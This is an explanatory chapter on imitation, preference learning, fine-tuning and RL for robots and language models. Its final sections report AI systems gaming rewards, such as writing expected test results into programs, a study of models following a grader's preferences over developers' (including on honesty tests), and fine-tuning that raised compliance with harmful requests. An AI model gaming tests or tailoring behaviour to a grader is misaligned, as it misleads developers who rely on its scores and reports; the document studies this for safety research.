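The demonstrator doesn't need to have the same kind of body as the robot. A human video can't supply joint angles for a one-legged robot to track, but a person can judge how similar the two movements look. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, showed people 0.3-second clips of the one-legged robot beside matching clips from a video and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the ratings, and RL used its predictions as the reward. The researchers report that the robot learned to backflip from a single YouTube video of a person. At first the robot moved at random and most clips got low ratings, so the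 network had few highly rated clips to learn from, even though accurate predictions mattered most for those.

### Letting a model make the comparisons

A vision-language model can compare clips without tiring, although each answer takes computing time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, found that such models often don't choose between clips that look alike, and are less accurate on these pairs when they do. Some also tended to choose whichever clip came later. *SPEAR* therefore has the model describe each clip separately before comparing them. It also trains a small network to predict which pairs the model will be able to choose between, and favours those pairs.

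The model first writes a rough reward as code, because early in training there is nothing worth comparing. This reward is based on quantities the robot can measure, such as the distance between objects. RL uses it until progress stalls, then switches to the reward learned from comparisons. The written reward has much the same role as a demonstration does in the combined methods.

The table gives average success rates on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. RL-VLM-F also learns from a model's comparisons, while Text2Reward uses only a reward function that a model wrote.

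| Task | Text2Reward | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 17.0% | 11.3% | 87.0% |
| Pressing a button | 22.3% | 12.9% | 58.2% |
| Opening a window | 54.1% | 81.1% | 94.3% |
| Closing a door | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of all six tasks | 46.4% | 65.3% | 88.2% |

On the drawer task, both simpler methods nearly always failed and the combination usually succeeded, which supports the idea that a rough guide and comparisons solve different problems. Wu and colleagues also trained a real two-armed robot on three tasks from scratch. A model can misjudge behaviour because of the camera angle, just as a person can, so someone should still check the finished policy by other means.

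### Asking about one quality at a time

For a long task, it may be unclear which attempt was better. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast.

One method asks people to compare two complete attempts at a task on several qualities, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. In a task involving toast, people named the qualities themselves, and 295 pairs of videos produced 1,477 answers. Each answer took a little over half as long as an answer to a single overall question, because people watched each pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it.

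The reward model takes the name of a quality and scores the attempt on it, using the same preference formula as before. The policy, a fine-tuned π0.5, trains on both good and bad attempts, with the scores written into its instruction. At run time, the team asks for high scores in the instruction. This resembles the quality labels in π0.7, except that a network works out the scores from comparisons.

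The table shows results on a real robot arm, with 20 rollouts for each method on each task. The "successes added" policy imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. The "one overall question" policy had roughly as many answers as the policy with separate qualities.

| Task | Cloning | Successes added | One overall question | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
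| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The advantage on shorts alone, 11 successes against 6, could be chance, but the pattern across the tasks is strong. The cube task favours the new method, because a single overall score can't tell the policy which bowl to use this time. Without that task, the averages are still 73% for separate qualities and about 40% for both the overall question and the added successes. (The table-setting figures vary too little for 20 pass-or-fail attempts, so they probably include partial credit.)

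Separate scores can also let a policy combine behaviours that nobody demonstrated together. In a simulated task, the recordings showed the robot putting a nut on the left peg either quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy put the nut on that peg faster than any recording did.

### Comparisons against success labels

On the real robot, training on one overall comparison worked no better than adding successful attempts to the training data. A simulated task required the robot to put two objects into the correct boxes in the right order without dropping them. There, however, policies trained on overall comparisons succeeded in 73% to 79% of attempts, compared with only 17% for a method modelled on RECAP, which learns from success labels. Policies trained on comparisons of separate qualities succeeded in 84% of attempts, but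 their advantage over overall comparisons is within the margin of error.

The low score doesn't show that RECAP itself would fail. The recordings contained few complete successes, whereas RECAP's policies already succeeded fairly often before practice. Torne and colleagues also measured progress over one step, while RECAP uses 50, and they didn't test this method on the real robot.

How the policy uses the reward also matters. In the same simulated task, Torne and colleagues' policy succeeded 84% of the time when it received the separate-quality scores as input, but only 18% when the scores were used just to weight the recordings. A team that gets poor results from comparisons should therefore check the training method before blaming the judges.

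Success labels are the simpler choice when an attempt either works or doesn't, as in plugging in a cable, and the policy already succeeds sometimes. Comparisons are worth the extra effort when successes are too rare to learn from, or when successful attempts differ in ways that matter, such as how neatly a shirt is folded. For a long task with several such qualities, the robot results favour asking about each one separately. All but one of Torne and colleagues' real tasks began with 100 to 148 demonstrations, so comparisons there improved on imitation rather than replacing it.

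## Demonstrations and their limits in training language models

Language models also learn by imitation. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a pretrained language model on examples of requests and good answers, which makes it behavioural cloning applied to text. The observation is all the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the horizon is the number of tokens in the answer. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises

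$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Pretraining uses the same loss on web pages and other text, so a language model has already imitated a great deal of human writing before fine-tuning.

Text demonstrations avoid several of the problems of robot demonstrations. Tokens are discrete, so a model can match an expert exactly, as the log-loss guarantee requires. People already know how to use a keyboard, and it records every action available to the model. A writer can also fix a bad sentence before submitting the answer, whereas a robot operator's mistake stays in the recording.

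Written demonstrations are hard to get when the writer can't do the task or would need days for each example. They can also leave out the most useful part of the work, because people do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from both demonstrations and comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how a team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model learned from these pairs, as in the 2017 preference method, and RL trained the fine-tuned model to maximise

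$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the learned reward. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were after fine-tuning on demonstrations. At the optimum, a reward advantage of Δr multiplies an answer's odds by e^(Δr/β). An answer that was originally a million times less likely than another therefore needs a reward advantage of about 14β to catch up.

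The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time over those of the largest model trained only on demonstrations. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show that an hour of ranking improves a model more than an hour of writing demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that the held-out loss of their fine-tuned models began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations, while people's ratings of the answers kept improving. As with Cowling's robot policies, stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have produced a worse model.

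### Copying a stronger model

Once ChatGPT was available, developers could collect its answers instead of paying people to write demonstrations. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

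But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, broadly copying ChatGPT did not improve the original models and sometimes made them worse, however much data the team added. One copy explained the difference between two RL algorithms with ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the explanation was completely wrong.

The smaller model has a similar problem to the robot that can't see the shirt seam. ChatGPT answers from knowledge that the smaller model lacks, so the smaller model can learn to imitate confident answers without learning how to get them right. Vedder explains in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that the loss encourages this, because a confident guess usually shares more wording with the correct answer than an admission of ignorance does.

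Copying a narrow skill worked much better. Training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about Wikipedia facts brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding general conversations. The study is therefore evidence against using a modest set of chats to transfer broad ability to a weak model, but it is weaker evidence against copying a specific skill.

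### The working that people leave out

A textbook solution to a maths problem rarely includes the failed attempts that led to it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on sets of about 20,000 examples. The first three sets in the table use the same maths questions. The fourth uses Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

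| Training examples | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Short solutions written by people | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| A model's final solutions | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| The same solutions with the model's full working | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Countdown answers with full working | 41.7% | 43.8% |

The human solutions were of mixed quality and sometimes skipped steps, so the poor result from training on them doesn't apply to all human writing. The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the working, which accounts for 49 percentage points on the maths test. Even the working from a simple number game helped with competition maths, probably because it showed the model how to check a result and go back after a mistake. Written solutions that omit these steps have the same gap as robot demonstrations that contain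 no recoveries.

People could write down their false starts, but this would be slow for thousands of hard problems, and they may not remember every step. The step-by-step working in this experiment came from Qwen3-32B, whose training included RL.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A model can learn to write out its reasoning without fine-tuning on examples of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model that then learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compared maths answers with the known solutions and ran code against tests. It also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, but did not score the reasoning itself.

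For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward r_i with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage A of about 1.73 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of about −0.58 and become less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is the same, so the model learns nothing about solving that question.

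During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and its most common answer was scored. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The result shows that human-written reasoning isn't necessary at that stage. However, pretraining had already produced a model that could solve some of the problems. If the model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success 93% of the time.

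DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, first by fine-tuning it on thousands of demonstrations in a more conversational style, then with RL, more fine-tuning and more RL. Supervised fine-tuning followed by RL is common practice when a reliable reward is available, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

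### Fine-tuning compared with RL

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could handle changed rules. In a navigation task, the directions were compass points in training but terms such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. RL raised the accuracy of individual steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. In a card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. RL still needed some fine-tuning first, so that the model gave its answers in a consistent format.

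Ren and colleagues argue that such failures depend on how teams fine-tune their models. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long reasoning, and some other studies trained only briefly. Ren and colleagues also found little transfer from maths to other subjects after one pass through demonstrations that showed full working. Over eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then rose above the original model's. Their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse.

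They also compared SFT with RL, using the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't treat this as evidence that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of total compute and RL depends heavily on its settings.

Comparisons of RL and SFT may also be unfair because RL typically generates several answers to each question, while SFT often uses one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on maths and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did less well, but caught up when the dataset had as many answers per question as RL had used. About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers in this larger dataset were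 wrong, yet including them helped, perhaps because many contained correct steps.

The best fine-tuned model did better than the RL model, but 90% of its demonstrations came from a model that had already learned by RL. Ren and colleagues' demonstrations also came from a model trained partly by RL. These studies show that SFT can spread a skill widely once some model has it. They are not evidence that people could have written equally useful demonstrations.

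### Whether errors compound in text

Amin and colleagues say that compounding error is a smaller problem for systems with a static output, such as language models, than for robots that continually interact with the world. A mistake in text doesn't disturb any physical objects, and a model can often fix it by writing a correction. But every token a model writes becomes part of its next observation. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* warns that errors can therefore compound in a model trained on another model's text, especially in long answers.

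Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing

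$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps without error. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written working, had less than an even chance of a perfect record within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

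To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count as a new one. With a correct history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and using a larger model did not remove the effect. This is strong evidence that errors can compound in text, because only the correctness of the history changed while its length stayed the same.

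Vedder describes a similar problem in early chatbots, which treated their own wrong answers as evidence in later turns. In conversations written by people, relying on an earlier statement is sensible because it often reflects what the speaker knows. A model's guess doesn't reflect such knowledge, so a model that relies on its own guess shows causal confusion, as in the brake-light example.

Models trained by RL to reason before answering did not show the effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may train models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, so RL may not fully explain the stability.

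Reasoning models could also do far more additions in a single reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing out its working, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. Newer models can keep performing well on longer tasks with feedback, as GPT-6 Astra did in the LADDER robot benchmark.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, but Sinha and colleagues found that past errors had the same effect in tests where models act as agents, including online shopping. Amin and colleagues' distinction is therefore reasonable for a short answer, but less so for an agent that, much like a robot, takes many actions and responds to the results.

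### Correcting a model's own text

*On-policy distillation* applies the idea behind DAgger to language models, with a stronger model as the expert:

1. The student model answers a request in its own words.
2. The teacher model reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
3. Each token gets a penalty, log π_student − log π_teacher.
4. Training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely, and the student writes new answers.

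If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is ln 60, or about 4.1. The penalty is zero if they give the token the same probability. Thinking Machines Lab compares ordinary SFT to watching a chess grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach, and RL to playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

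On-policy distillation can take much less computing than RL. In tests by Qwen3's developers, a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after copying a teacher's answers reached 67.6% after 17,920 processor-hours of RL, but 74.4% after 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts, and estimates that ordinary SFT would have needed about 1.6 million more examples. That estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend well beyond the data. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to create the teacher.

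The teacher's corrections are most useful early in a mistake. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because it followed naturally from the text before it.

Long mistakes can also mislead the teacher. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) asked teachers to finish students' attempts from different points. Teachers reached the correct answer much less often when they took over a wrong attempt at a later point. The paper proposes using the whole of successful attempts but only the beginning of failed ones. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) calls the problem "teacher drift" and finds it even in teachers with privileged information. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) explains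 that such a teacher may, for example, see the reference solution.

Fu, Huang and colleagues note that the developers of several models, including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, report using on-policy distillation or a similar method. Training a student model to imitate a teacher on text the student wrote makes the student more reliable, but the teacher's ability still limits it. To surpass the teacher, the student needs another signal, such as a reward for correct answers.

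### Learning what the grader rewards

A reward can favour any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour its designers didn't want. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale RL. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final RL stage of DeepSeek-R1. Checkable rewards are safer, but models can exploit them too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program.

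A model that exploits one faulty test may have learned only a narrow habit. A broader worry is *reward-seeking*, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model then behaves the same way as a model with the motives they intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set the grader's preferences against the developers'. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developers prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's texts reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses list comprehensions than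 the second. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developers' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

The team applied this test to several stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as RL continued. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively small, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents.

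The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The late-stage model's decision to keep its promise depended far more than the early-stage model's on what the grader rewarded, according to the documents. A good score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model expects honesty to earn a reward.

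To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports the measure, but the main result comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. The main experiment also compares earlier and later stages of RL, so it doesn't test how RL differs from imitation.

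### Whether imitation is safer

One argument for staying with human demonstrations is that people can inspect them before training. A model that copies them well will answer much as their writers would have. Imitation also doesn't train the model to raise a grader's score, so it doesn't reward the model for deceiving the grader. A company might reasonably accept the limits of imitation in return for these advantages if its assistant answers questions a skilled employee can already answer.

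How much safety imitation provides depends on what the model copies. GPT-3, which was pretrained on web text, made up information in 41% of answers that were supposed to rely only on a supplied text, compared with 21% for InstructGPT, which was trained partly by RL. Someone who favours imitation can fairly reply that web text is a poor set of demonstrations and that carefully chosen ones would do better.

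Even harmless demonstrations can have harmful effects. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths solutions with full working, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. Justifications for answering, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the working and 6.3% before training. The demonstrations were about maths, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content would probably have approved them.

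A model trained only by imitation can still favour its grader. Højmark and colleagues produced such a model using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, to validate their measure. Many developers now train models on the output of an RL-trained model, which could pass on such tendencies along with its skills. The argument that an imitation-trained model behaves like a person applies only when people wrote the demonstrations.

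The main drawback of relying on people is a less capable model. DeepSeek argues that human examples cap a model's performance, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results show how much RL can add in maths. A model trained without RL may also be more likely to build on its own errors, which would make it less safe.

Developers can try to combine the two by penalising a model for moving away from its demonstrations, as InstructGPT's training did. How much this restrains the model depends on β and on the model's starting point. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. By the earlier formula, which applies only roughly to this method, a reward advantage of 0.014 would be enough to make a one-in-a-million answer competitive. A larger β keeps the model closer to the demonstrations but makes it harder for the model to learn anything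 they don't contain.

On-policy distillation is another compromise. Thinking Machines Lab calls the method's training signal "unhackable" in the sense that a low penalty always means the teacher would likely have written the same text. This protects against a faulty reward model, but it also treats any bad habits the teacher has as correct.

If a developer uses RL, Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking at several stages of training, not only after release. Training against bad behaviour once it appears may only change the model's prediction of what the grader will reward. Developers who save copies of the model throughout training can compare them and return to an earlier one if the grader gap starts to grow.
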